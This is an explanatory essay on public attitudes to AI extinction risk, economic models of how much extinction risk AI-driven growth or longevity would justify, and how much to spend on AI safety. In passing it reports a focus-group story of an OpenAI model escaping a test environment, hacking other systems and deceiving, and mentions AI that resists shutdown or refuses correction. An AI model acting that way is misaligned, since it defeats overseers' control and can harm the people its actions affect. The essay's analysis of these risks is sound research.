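In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues tried to lower the probability of human extinction at which people would make preventing it the highest priority. Half of the participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to become the highest priority. They then set a lower threshold for human extinction, with a median of 9.5% compared with 20% in the control group. This was the logical response, since extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people. But when they had to divide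 limited resources between preventing extinction and ordinary needs such as health care, they gave preventing extinction no more priority than the control group did.

Another experiment, with 568 people, included 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, the method of multiplying the size of a loss by its probability. Most participants learned it well enough to pass practice questions. The training had no effect on their priorities, and it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%. Perhaps people who have just practiced with probabilities become more careful about claiming large ones. Teaching the public to calculate expected value would not necessarily help those who warn about AI.

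Coleman and colleagues' data give some reason to doubt their suggestion that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favor preventing extinction, the control groups, which received no persuasion, averaged +0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second. Some other difference between the two surveys, possibly in the questions asked beforehand, apparently shifted priorities far more than either argument did. People may not have a settled view of how important preventing extinction is compared with schools and hospitals. If so, their priorities could change, but for reasons other than a better argument.

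One such reason could be an actual incident. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened to a script. In the first round, described in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the case for worrying about catastrophe rested on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

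In the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped from a closed test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, which involved Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Many were horrified, and catastrophic risks that had sounded like fearmongering in the first round now seemed plausible. This fits the third of Seismic's explanations, since the story gave people a real event to think about. It also fits what the skeptical forecasters said in 2023, that real demonstrations would change their minds more than theory would.

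Engagious gives no sample sizes, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, so we can't be sure the incident made the difference. For example, the new script acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. Participants responded by bringing up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which may have helped them follow the argument or made it feel like entertainment.

The same focus groups responded badly to a script in favor of AI. Participants did not believe its promises of large gains in health, longevity, food production and economic growth, and an endlessly patient tutor for their children, supposedly a parent's dream, did not appeal to them. At least in these groups, people put extinction behind rent, schools and other worries, not behind hopes of prosperity from AI. The people who do expect enormous gains from AI are mostly those building it or investing in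 it.

Participants also supported six specific policies, including government safety tests and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This is encouraging for Seismic's strategy of winning support through concerns about jobs and children, then pressing for laws that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. For example, a law requiring independent testing before release could protect a teenager from a harmful chatbot and also catch a model that resists shutdown. But a campaign about children could just as easily end with an age limit on chatbots, which might protect children but would not reduce the risk of extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* acknowledges this problem and advises campaigners to connect each everyday harm explicitly to broader rules.

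## One economist's calculation of how much extinction risk growth is worth

None of these message tests asked people how much extinction risk they would accept in return for becoming much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) works out an answer from what people already pay to stay alive. He treats advanced AI as a machine that society can switch on and off, and asks how long to leave it running. Each year it runs, everyone gets richer unusually fast, but it also has some chance of killing everyone.

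Gilson (2024) reports in *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* that the result surprised Jones. Under one common assumption about how people value money, they should accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction, but under another equally common assumption, they should accept about a 4% chance. Jones published the final version of the paper as *The AI Dilemma* (2024) in a leading economics journal.

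### When to switch the machine off

Suppose the machine makes consumption grow at a rate g and has a chance δ of ending the world in each year of use. After T years, the average person consumes

$$c = c_0 e^{gT},$$

where c₀ is consumption today. Let u(c) be utility, the economists' term for the well-being a person gets from a year of consuming c, and count death as zero. To keep the problem simple, Jones has all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Society chooses T and rolls the dice, and if it survives, everyone consumes c forever. The best T is the one that maximizes the chance of survival times the utility of the survivors:

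$$e^{-\delta T}\, u(c_0 e^{gT})$$

Running the machine slightly longer adds a risk δ of losing u(c). It also raises consumption by g × c, and each extra dollar adds some utility, written u′(c). Society should continue while the expected loss, δu(c), is smaller than the gain, gcu′(c), and stop when the two are equal. Rearranging gives the stopping rule:

$$v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c} = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

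The term v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones calculates today's figure from the value of a statistical life, which he takes to be $10 million. A 40-year-old American might live another 40 years, so each year is worth $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

If growth is 10% and the risk is 1% a year, the first year of use raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of losing something worth six times consumption. The expected loss is 6% of consumption, which is less than the gain, so society should start the machine. If the risk is 2% a year, the expected loss is 12% and the machine should stay off. The break-even risk is 10% divided by six, or about 1.7% a year. Hubinger's estimate of about 1% a year would justify starting the machine, but an estimate of 16% over ten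 years would not.

Even at an extinction risk of 1% a year, society should eventually stop using AI, because people value their lives more relative to their consumption as they get richer. When a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, the expected loss from another year of using AI equals the gain.

### Why one number changes the answer so much

How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, γ, a number for how quickly extra consumption loses its value to someone who already has much. Jones uses the standard formulas. If we measure consumption in multiples of today's, so that c is 1 now, then γ = 1 (known as log utility) gives

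$$u(c) = v(c) = 6 + \ln c.$$

The value of a year of life reaches 10 when ln c = 4, which means that people are e⁴ ≈ 55 times richer. At 10% growth that takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is

$$1 - e^{-0.01 \times 40} \approx 33\%.$$

With γ = 2, the formulas are

$$u(c) = 7 - \frac{1}{c}, \qquad v(c) = 7c - 1.$$

Now the value of a year of life reaches 10 when c = 11/7, so people should stop when they are only 57% richer.

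| Risk aversion | Years of use if δ = 1% | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk | Years of use if δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | 0 |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% | 0 |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% | 0 |

A 55-fold rise is about the gap between living standards in the United States and in the least developed countries. People with γ = 2 would turn down most of it because extra income adds less and less to their utility as they get richer.

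| Consumption | Utility if γ = 1 | Utility if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Twice today's | 6.69 | 6.50 |
| 10 times | 8.30 | 6.90 |
| 55 times | 10.01 | 6.98 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7.00 |

With log utility, every doubling adds 0.69, whether it takes someone from $40,000 to $80,000 or from $2 million to $4 million. With γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and the total never passes 7. The 40-year gamble has a 67% chance of survival. People with log utility would expect 0.67 × 10.01 ≈ 6.7 from it, which is more than the 6 they have. People with γ = 2 would expect only 0.67 × 6.98 ≈ 4.7, because the extra money adds too little to make up for the risk of dying.

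γ has no effect on whether to start the machine, since a year of life is worth six years of consumption today in every row. It only determines when to stop.

Growiec and Prettner report that most estimates of γ from individual behavior are above 1, and they consider 1.5 realistic. They warn that economists estimate γ from how people handle ordinary changes in income, and that nobody knows whether it describes people's attitude to extinction. The calculation therefore extrapolates from small, familiar risks to one that nobody has experienced.

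### Infinite wealth and longer lives

Jones's second model covers the possibility that advanced AI can't be switched off again. Society decides once whether to adopt AI. Adoption carries a single, immediate risk of extinction, but if humanity survives, growth is permanently faster. If society refuses, consumption still grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100. In some versions, AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy to 200. Jones calculates the highest risk at which adopting AI is still better than refusing it.

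| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (nearly log) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, infinite consumption can raise utility only from 6 to 7, so people should accept an extinction risk of at most 1 in 7, or 14%, even if the economy would not grow without AI. Ordinary growth would take them part of the way to 7 anyway, which halves the cut-off. Log utility has no upper limit, so any chance of survival, however small, would justify a gamble on infinite wealth. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature uses a γ above 1.

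The median AI researcher's 2023 estimate of 5% is almost exactly the cut-off for γ = 2 and 10% growth. The researchers' mean estimate of 16.2% is more than three times that cut-off, while the superforecasters' 0.38% is below every cut-off in the table. People who agree on all of Jones's economics could therefore still disagree about whether to build the machine because they trust different forecasters.

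Longer lives raise the cut-offs far more than money does. Jones discounts future well-being by 1% a year, on top of the 1% chance of dying, so one unit of utility a year is worth 1/0.02 = 50 units in total. If AI halves the death rate, the same yearly unit is worth 1/0.015 ≈ 67. A 25% chance of losing all 67 leaves an expected 50, so longer lives alone justify a risk of extinction of up to 25%. Extra money adds less well-being as people get richer, but in this model the second century of life is as good as the first. In Jones's words, deaths from disease and deaths from extinction are "in the same units".

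Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical progress, discounting the future less lowers the cut-off for γ = 2 from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more of what people value. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cut-off to 91%, because everyone in a long future would benefit from living longer. Part of this increase comes from Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays the same, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. But even with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50%.

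This is probably the best economic argument for taking large risks with AI, and it applies most to old and sick people. But the size of the risk it justifies depends on a very optimistic medical forecast. If AI cut the death rate by a tenth instead of half, the same calculation would justify a risk of only 5%.

The argument also assumes that the cures require the dangerous AI. Jones mentions that AI already helps with protein folding and drug discovery, so safer systems might produce many of the same cures after a delay. If AI would halve a 1% annual death rate, an extra 0.5% of the population dies in each year of waiting. Leaving money aside, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk has fallen as far as it can.

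Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model in a forum post, *The AI Dilemma*, to test a six-month pause. He assumed 30% growth and that the pause would lower the annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases the pause did slight harm because it postponed the growth. It helped only if γ was low and either people discounted the future little or the risk fell to 0.9%. The best result was a 3.3% gain in the value of the future, and the typical loss was around 0.4%. His model did not include medical benefits, and he cautions against taking the figures literally.

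### A more pessimistic calculation

Jones's machine does its killing at the moment of adoption or never. Growiec and Prettner allow for slower disasters by dividing the risk into four steps, each with its own probability: AI that can do every job arrives (p₁), it takes over the important decisions (p₂), its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃), or its goals are good at first but nobody can correct them later (p₄). The last case might involve an AI that runs the economy well for decades but won't change course when its factories turn out to be poisoning people. The total probability of disaster is

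$$p_1 p_2 \left[\, p_3 + (1 - p_3)\, p_4 \right].$$

If each step has a 50% chance, this comes to 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 19%. The three better outcomes are that such AI never arrives, that it arrives but humans keep making the decisions, and that it takes over and serves people well. Only the last brings explosive growth, because in this model humans making the decisions would slow the economy down.

Growiec and Prettner then ask what risk of extinction a planner who wanted the best for humanity would accept. In their main case, γ is 1.5, people discount the future by 3% a year, and growth rises from 1.75% to 30%. The planner should accept an immediate risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%. If extinction is certain but comes later, AI is worth having only if humanity survives for at least another 196 years. If the risk keeps rising in step with the logarithm of consumption, the planner should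 never build AI.

They agree with Jones that the answer depends heavily on γ. With log utility, their cut-off for immediate extinction rises from 0.28% to 45%. But the 0.28% cut-off is far stricter than any in Jones's table, even though they assume three times as much growth.

Most of that gap comes from how the two models value a life. Jones values a year of life at six years of consumption, to match what Americans pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption relative to a subsistence minimum, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or some $17 million at American living standards. Hardly anyone pays that much for safety. With Jones's figure of six, the same calculation gives a cut-off of about 16%. Growiec and Prettner's warning that low risks of extinction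 can outweigh enormous gains still holds for a γ of 2 or 3, but the 0.28% cut-off is a poor guide to how much risk people would accept.

A planner can accept a gamble and still care about the danger. Growiec and Prettner's planner with log utility would rather take a 45% risk than go without AI, but would also give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year, to remove a 10% risk. In both models, the best choice is to have the growth and lower the risk. Jones examined the cost of doing so in a later paper.

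### Whether AI will bring 10% growth

Jones chose a growth rate of 10% to be generous to AI, since the US economy has grown by about 2% per person a year for 150 years. His first model also overstates the gain by assuming no growth without AI. When Houlden added ordinary growth of 2%, the best length of time to run the machine, assuming nearly log utility, fell from 37 years to 15.

Most economists expect growth of much less than 10% a year. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s. In a scenario where AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist still expected only 3.5% and the median AI expert 5.3%. Economists wrote that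 electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, and that an aging population and shortages of energy and chips would slow growth. According to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, the economists gave the 2030 scenario a 14% chance. Their 80% range for growth in that scenario ran from 1% to 7%, all below Jones's figure.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's capabilities to explode but consider annual economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5% is a more reasonable baseline, and point out that even this would double incomes in about 15 years. Growth of 16.6% would make a country ten times richer in 15 years and a hundred times richer in 30.

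They list five conditions that would all have to hold for double-digit growth. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy. People would have to keep spending heavily on what it produced, instead of on personal services or scarce goods such as land, and somebody would need enough income to buy the output. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too much of that output, and AI would have to automate research so that technology kept improving explosively. Moll and Imas have bet money that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

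People in the AI industry often expect faster growth. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, who suggested 10 to 15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who forecast 30% or more. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) collects published predictions of AI's contribution to growth, which range from 0.1 to 18 percentage points a year.

The table applies a rough version of Jones's rule to some of these forecasts. Dividing the growth above the usual 2% by six gives the highest annual extinction risk at which starting the machine is worthwhile.

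| Forecast | Extra growth per year | Highest acceptable annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu's estimate (productivity only) | 0.07 points | 0.01% |
| Economists, if AI progress is rapid | 1.5 points | 0.25% |
| Moll and Imas's baseline | 2 to 3 points | 0.3 to 0.5% |
| AI experts, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3 points | 0.55% |
| Amodei's range | 8 to 13 points | 1.3 to 2.2% |
| Aschenbrenner's forecast | 28 points | 4.7% |

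At Hubinger's 1% a year, only the last two forecasts would justify starting. Researchers' median estimate of 5%, spread over a century, is an annual risk of about 0.05%, which is acceptable under every forecast except Acemoglu's.

Jones suggests that risk and growth may rise and fall together, because an AI too weak to transform the economy would probably also be too weak to kill everyone. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* fits this idea, since it links the company's most extreme growth scenario to AI that improves itself, which many people who fear extinction also worry about. If risk and growth shrank in proportion, the ratio in Jones's rule would stay the same and modest growth would be no reason for extra caution.

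But the danger and the growth need not shrink in proportion. The danger depends mainly on what AI systems can do, whereas growth also depends on how quickly businesses adopt them, whether regulators allow it and whether customers can pay. Moll and Imas expect very capable AI and fairly slow growth, and so do the economists whom Karger and colleagues asked about rapid progress. Under Jones's rule this combination is bad because society would face the danger years before it received most of the money. Evidence so far gives this view some support. In mid-2026, when AI could already do much skilled work, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that its effect on overall US productivity still appeared small.

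More data may not settle the disagreement soon. According to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Acemoglu and the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula for AI's effect on productivity but with different inputs, and Aghion and Bunel's result was at least seven times as large as Acemoglu's. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that the two camps stay far apart even when they have incentives to find common ground, and suggests that their prior beliefs are the reason.

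Growth forecasts also tend to leave out extinction. In Anthropic's scenarios for 2030, the economy is between 1.6% and 32.4% larger than it would be without AI, and annual growth reaches 15% in the most extreme case, according to i-SCOOP's *How AI could shape economic growth in 2030 according to Anthropic*. The company says its model excludes "possible catastrophic risks", as Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out. That is normal for an economic forecast, but a reader comparing the three scenarios will see only the benefits side of Jones's calculation.

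### Who takes the risk and who gets the money

Jones says that his values for δ are "completely made up". He chose them to show how the trade-off works, and told Gilson that his results are neither predictions nor recommendations. The choice of value matters most with log utility, where running the machine for 40 years is justified if the risk is 1% a year, but running it at all is not justified if the risk is 2%. No survey of experts is precise enough to distinguish 1% from 2%. The second model calculates a cut-off instead of assuming a risk, but somebody still has to decide whether the actual risk is above or below it.

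The model also assumes that a single planner chooses for everyone. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model*, a forum post that builds on the paper, calls this "a big if". In reality, a few competing companies make most of the decisions, and Jones suspects that their founders tolerate more risk than the average person.

Future generations have almost no influence on the result of the first model. Extinction would deprive them of their lives and growth would make them richer, so adding more of them increases the loss from extinction and the gain from growth equally. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each individual has the same chance of dying either way. Bostrom and Ord would object that humanity can recover from losing 10% of its population but not from extinction. Jones accepts that many people share this instinct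 and that it could lead to lower cut-offs. Most members of the public in Schubert and colleagues' study did not see the loss of the future as the greater part of the harm from extinction.

Unequal gains can change the answer as well. Take the case where γ is 2 and people stop after 4.5 years, when average consumption has risen by 57%. If everyone gets the same share, expected utility rises from 6 to 6.08, so the gamble is only just worth taking. Suppose instead that half the population gets all the extra consumption and the other half gets nothing. The lucky half reaches a utility of 6.53, the rest stay at 6, and everyone still faces a 4% chance of death:

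$$0.956 \times \frac{6.53 + 6}{2} \approx 5.99$$

The gamble is now slightly worse than leaving the machine off, even though the economy has grown just as much. This degree of inequality is plausible. In the rapid scenario, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected the richest tenth of US households to own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* gets its forecast of 18 percentage points of extra growth from a model in which wages fall by about 85%. People who live on their wages would then face the risk of extinction, and they would also get poorer unless governments redistributed the gains.

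Jones finds that poorer people should accept more risk than richer ones, because an extra thousand dollars is worth more to them. If γ is 2, someone who consumes $20,000 a year values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption, and should start a machine that produces 10% annual growth if the annual risk is below 4%. If the risk is 1% a year, they should run it for about 11 years and stop when they consume about $63,000 a year. Someone who consumes $80,000 a year values a year of life at 13 years of consumption, and should not start the machine at that risk.

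A poor country might therefore reasonably want faster AI development than a rich one, as long as it expected to share in the growth. But it can't take the risk alone, because human extinction would kill people in every country. By the same reasoning, the founders of AI companies should be among the most cautious people, since they have the least to gain from more money.

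## How much it would be worth spending to lower the risk

Society may never get to decide when to switch advanced AI off. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build it anyway, and asks what share of national income should go to making extinction less likely. Under most of the assumptions he considers, he finds that the share should be at least 1% of GDP a year, or more than $310 billion in the United States.

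He counts only the lives of people now alive. Shulman and Thornley recommend this approach to governments in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They think arguments based on all future generations would require extreme sacrifices from the present one, which a democracy can't impose.

### From Covid to a price per person

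Covid-19 posed a mortality risk of about 0.3% to Americans. They gave up nearly 4% of GDP by staying home and closing businesses to limit the deaths. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

He admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody showed 4% to be the right amount. An earlier model he built with two colleagues implied that Americans would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid a virus that killed 0.44% of them. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on his paper, Chevalier (2025) also notes that money spent on preventing extinction protects even countries that pay nothing, whereas people who stayed home in the pandemic mostly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first.

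The value of a statistical life is a firmer starting point. It implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's GDP per head, but it protects all of a person's remaining years, perhaps 40. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, people could spread the payment over that period, at roughly 5 to 10% of their income each year. But $100,000 is what removing the whole risk is worth, and spending might remove only a little of it.

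### The three factors

Jones therefore multiplies three numbers. If s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \text{effectiveness} \times \text{risk} \times \text{value of life}.$$

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when everyone spends 1% more on reducing it. He guesses at least 0.01, which means that 1% more spending would lower a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. For the risk itself he uses 1% over two decades. The value of life is $10 million divided by average consumption of $56,000, or about 180 years of consumption. Together they give

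$$0.01 \times 1\% \times 180 = 1.8\%.$$

In a January 2025 draft, Jones called it "likely optimal" to spend at least this much. By March he had softened that to "could be optimal".

In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari does the same calculation in dollars, multiplying 0.01 by $100,000 to get $1,000 per person. He puts two question marks over the 0.01, the only one of the three numbers not based on a survey or a market price.

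### What the full model recommends

Each additional dollar should reduce risk by less, because the best projects get money first. The full model in the March 2025 version of the paper allows for this. Its baseline case assumes a risk aversion of 2 and a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Half of that risk would remain no matter how much was spent. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest, lowering the total from 1% to 0.75%. The table shows the share of GDP that Jones finds it best to spend on reducing the risk in each of the ten years, with one assumption changed at a time.

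| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

He also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere from 0 to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. "The right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now," he told Gilson (2026).

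Zero is the best answer when the risk is low and the available methods are weak. Removing all of the removable risk in the baseline case is worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Jones multiplies this by the fraction that a year's GDP would remove and by the number of years of spending:

$$0.5 \times 10 \times 0.6 = 3$$

If the result is below 1, society should spend nothing. That would happen if the initial risk were 0.1%, or if spending were only a fifth as effective.

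However, the 10 in this sum is hard to defend, because the formula then includes the risk removed by ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Without the 10, the result is 0.3, so the best level of spending in the baseline case is zero. The cost in dollars also exceeds the benefit. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000 and lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, and even removing the whole risk would be worth only $100,000.

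Counting all ten years of costs has the same effect on the answer as dividing the risk by ten. The 15.8% is therefore the best share for someone who expects a 10% risk over ten years, close to Hubinger's estimate, and 8.3% is best for a 5% risk. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The simple formula's $1,000 per person is a single payment, so it also has to be spread over the ten years, which makes it $100 a year per person, or $34 billion a year for the whole country.

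The case for spending more can still be strong, but it depends much more on the size of the risk, and on how well the methods for lowering it work, than the published percentages suggest. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, straightforward to justify. Over ten years that is $1 trillion, or about $3,000 per American. At $10 million per life, this spending pays off if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.97%. Spending 1% of GDP a year would have to lower the risk by about 0.09 points.

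### What companies, donors and governments spend

Donors' spending is the easiest to total. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main foundations and funds that pay for technical safety research, AI policy work, and training for people entering the field. Their grants come to about $0.57 billion for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026.

The 2026 figure is probably too high. It includes $1 billion that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has allocated to catastrophic risks of all kinds, not just AI. It also includes an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had not published a list of its AI grants. Some money is counted twice because funds give to each other. A forum version of the bulletin, also titled *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), says that the big donors other than the OpenAI Foundation have been in the field for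 a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors.

Companies rarely disclose what they spend on safety. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). R&D World reports that the company spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of the year. If the same 6% applied to the whole research and development budget, Anthropic would be spending about $1.2 billion a year on safety. This estimate is rough because that week may not have been typical, and safety's share of salaries may differ from its share of compute.

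Staff numbers also look small. The people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, March 2026). OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling superintelligence, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). A group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio has called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety, which at Anthropic would be about $6.5 billion a year.

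Government money is spread across programs and hard to separate from other funding. Manifund mentions a British research fund of more than £27 million, partly funded by companies and foundations, and a US program that offers universities about $1.5 million per award. In September 2025, Chevalier observed that Congress and the president were cutting spending on AI risk while maintaining the budget for asteroid defense.

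The table compares these amounts with US GDP of about $31 trillion, although some of the donors are in other countries. Lashkari cites the climate figure.

| Spending | Amount per year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| US asteroid defense, 2025 | $0.3 billion | 0.001% |
| AI safety donors, 2025 | $0.57 billion | 0.002% |
| AI safety donors, expected for 2026 | $1.85 billion | 0.006% |
| Anthropic's safety work, rough rate for 2026 | $1.2 billion | 0.004% |
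| US spending against climate change | $190 to $370 billion | 0.6 to 1.2% |

If four other companies each spent as much on safety as Anthropic, total safety spending, including donations, would be around $8 billion, or 0.025% of GDP. That is less than a tenth of the $100 billion that Jones considers easy to justify, and less than a quarter of the $34 billion from the adjusted simple formula. Lashkari puts AI investment at about 1% of US GDP, which means donors gave roughly $1 to safety in 2025 for every $500 invested in AI.

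### Whether more money would lower the risk

All these comparisons assume that more spending would reduce the risk. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* puts the shortfall at more than a thousandfold. One reader asked how much each dollar is supposed to reduce the risk, and pointed out that many people working to reduce it accuse others in the field of making it worse.

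Jones deals with this uncertainty by trying many values. In his simulations, spending a year's GDP removes between 0 and 99% of the removable risk, and the removable part ranges from none of the risk to all of it. The simulations show how much the answer depends on effectiveness, but they provide no evidence about how effective spending is. Treating every value in the range as equally likely assumes that spending a year's GDP would, on average, remove about half of the removable risk. The range also excludes negative values, so the model cannot represent the reader's second worry, that some safety work helps companies build dangerous systems sooner. The slides from August 2025 label the basic calculation "Incomplete so far: how effective is mitigation?"

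Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, writes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger, and works out what that means for a regulator in an example based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below about 1%, and can allow development to take at most 30 months before a rival might catch up. Without new safety knowledge, the most advanced model would exceed the risk limit by a factor of 57, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all of a company's compute devoted to safety, they need at least 17 months. If research is half as productive, they need 34 months, and the regulator can't meet both limits even if the company devotes all its compute to safety.

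It is also unclear what counts as safety spending. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how fast AI develops, so society can't simply choose a safety budget and leave everything else unchanged. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and easier to sell. Jones doesn't settle which methods work, but suggests slowing down to invest in safety research or concentrating on narrower AI, such as systems for medical research.

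The objection about effectiveness is much stronger against spending hundreds of billions than against a modest increase. An extra $10 billion, which is more than the rough total above for current annual spending, would cost each American about $29. Valuing each life at $10 million, this would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 340,000. Some of the money could go to finding out which methods work, so that later spending would be better informed. But if the extra research mainly made AI more capable, even a small budget could do harm.

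Asteroid defense suggests that proving a measure works would not be enough to get it funded. In 2022 NASA showed that it could change an asteroid's path by crashing a spacecraft into it. Chevalier estimates that the American program cost about $3 billion over ten years and halved an already tiny risk, which saves about 4,000 American lives on average. That is roughly $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that the AI model uses for a life ten years from now. If $7.5 million is the right value, the country could have justified spending far more. The program also had public support. In a 2023 survey, 60% of Americans called asteroid defense NASA's highest priority, and only 9% thought the agency should not do it.

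She offers several possible reasons. People may not regard extinction as being as bad as all the individual deaths combined. They may want protection but be unable to judge whether the government is buying enough of it. That would be even harder to judge for AI, because experts disagree about the probability. Countries can also let others pay. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroids as the United States does, and most countries spend almost nothing. If the United States paid for research that prevented extinction by AI, Americans would bear the whole cost, but about 23 of every 24 people saved would live in other countries.

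## Why companies build systems their own leaders call dangerous

Like the countries that let others pay for asteroid defense, AI companies can leave others to bear nearly all of the harm from human extinction. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In November 2026, Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. An executive who believes such an estimate can still have reasons to keep building AI, and the strongest is probably that rivals would build it anyway.

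### What the companies expect to gain

Five technology companies plan to spend up to $828 billion in 2026 on data centers, chips and other infrastructure, much of it for AI, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Four of them raised their spending plans during the year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
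|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175 to 185 billion | $195 to 205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115 to 135 billion | $135 to 145 billion |
| SpaceX (includes Elon Musk's xAI) | – | up to $88 billion |

The total is about a hundred times the roughly $8 billion spent on AI safety each year, and most of these companies can't cover their share out of current income. In the third quarter, all of them except Microsoft spent more on such investments than their operations brought in.

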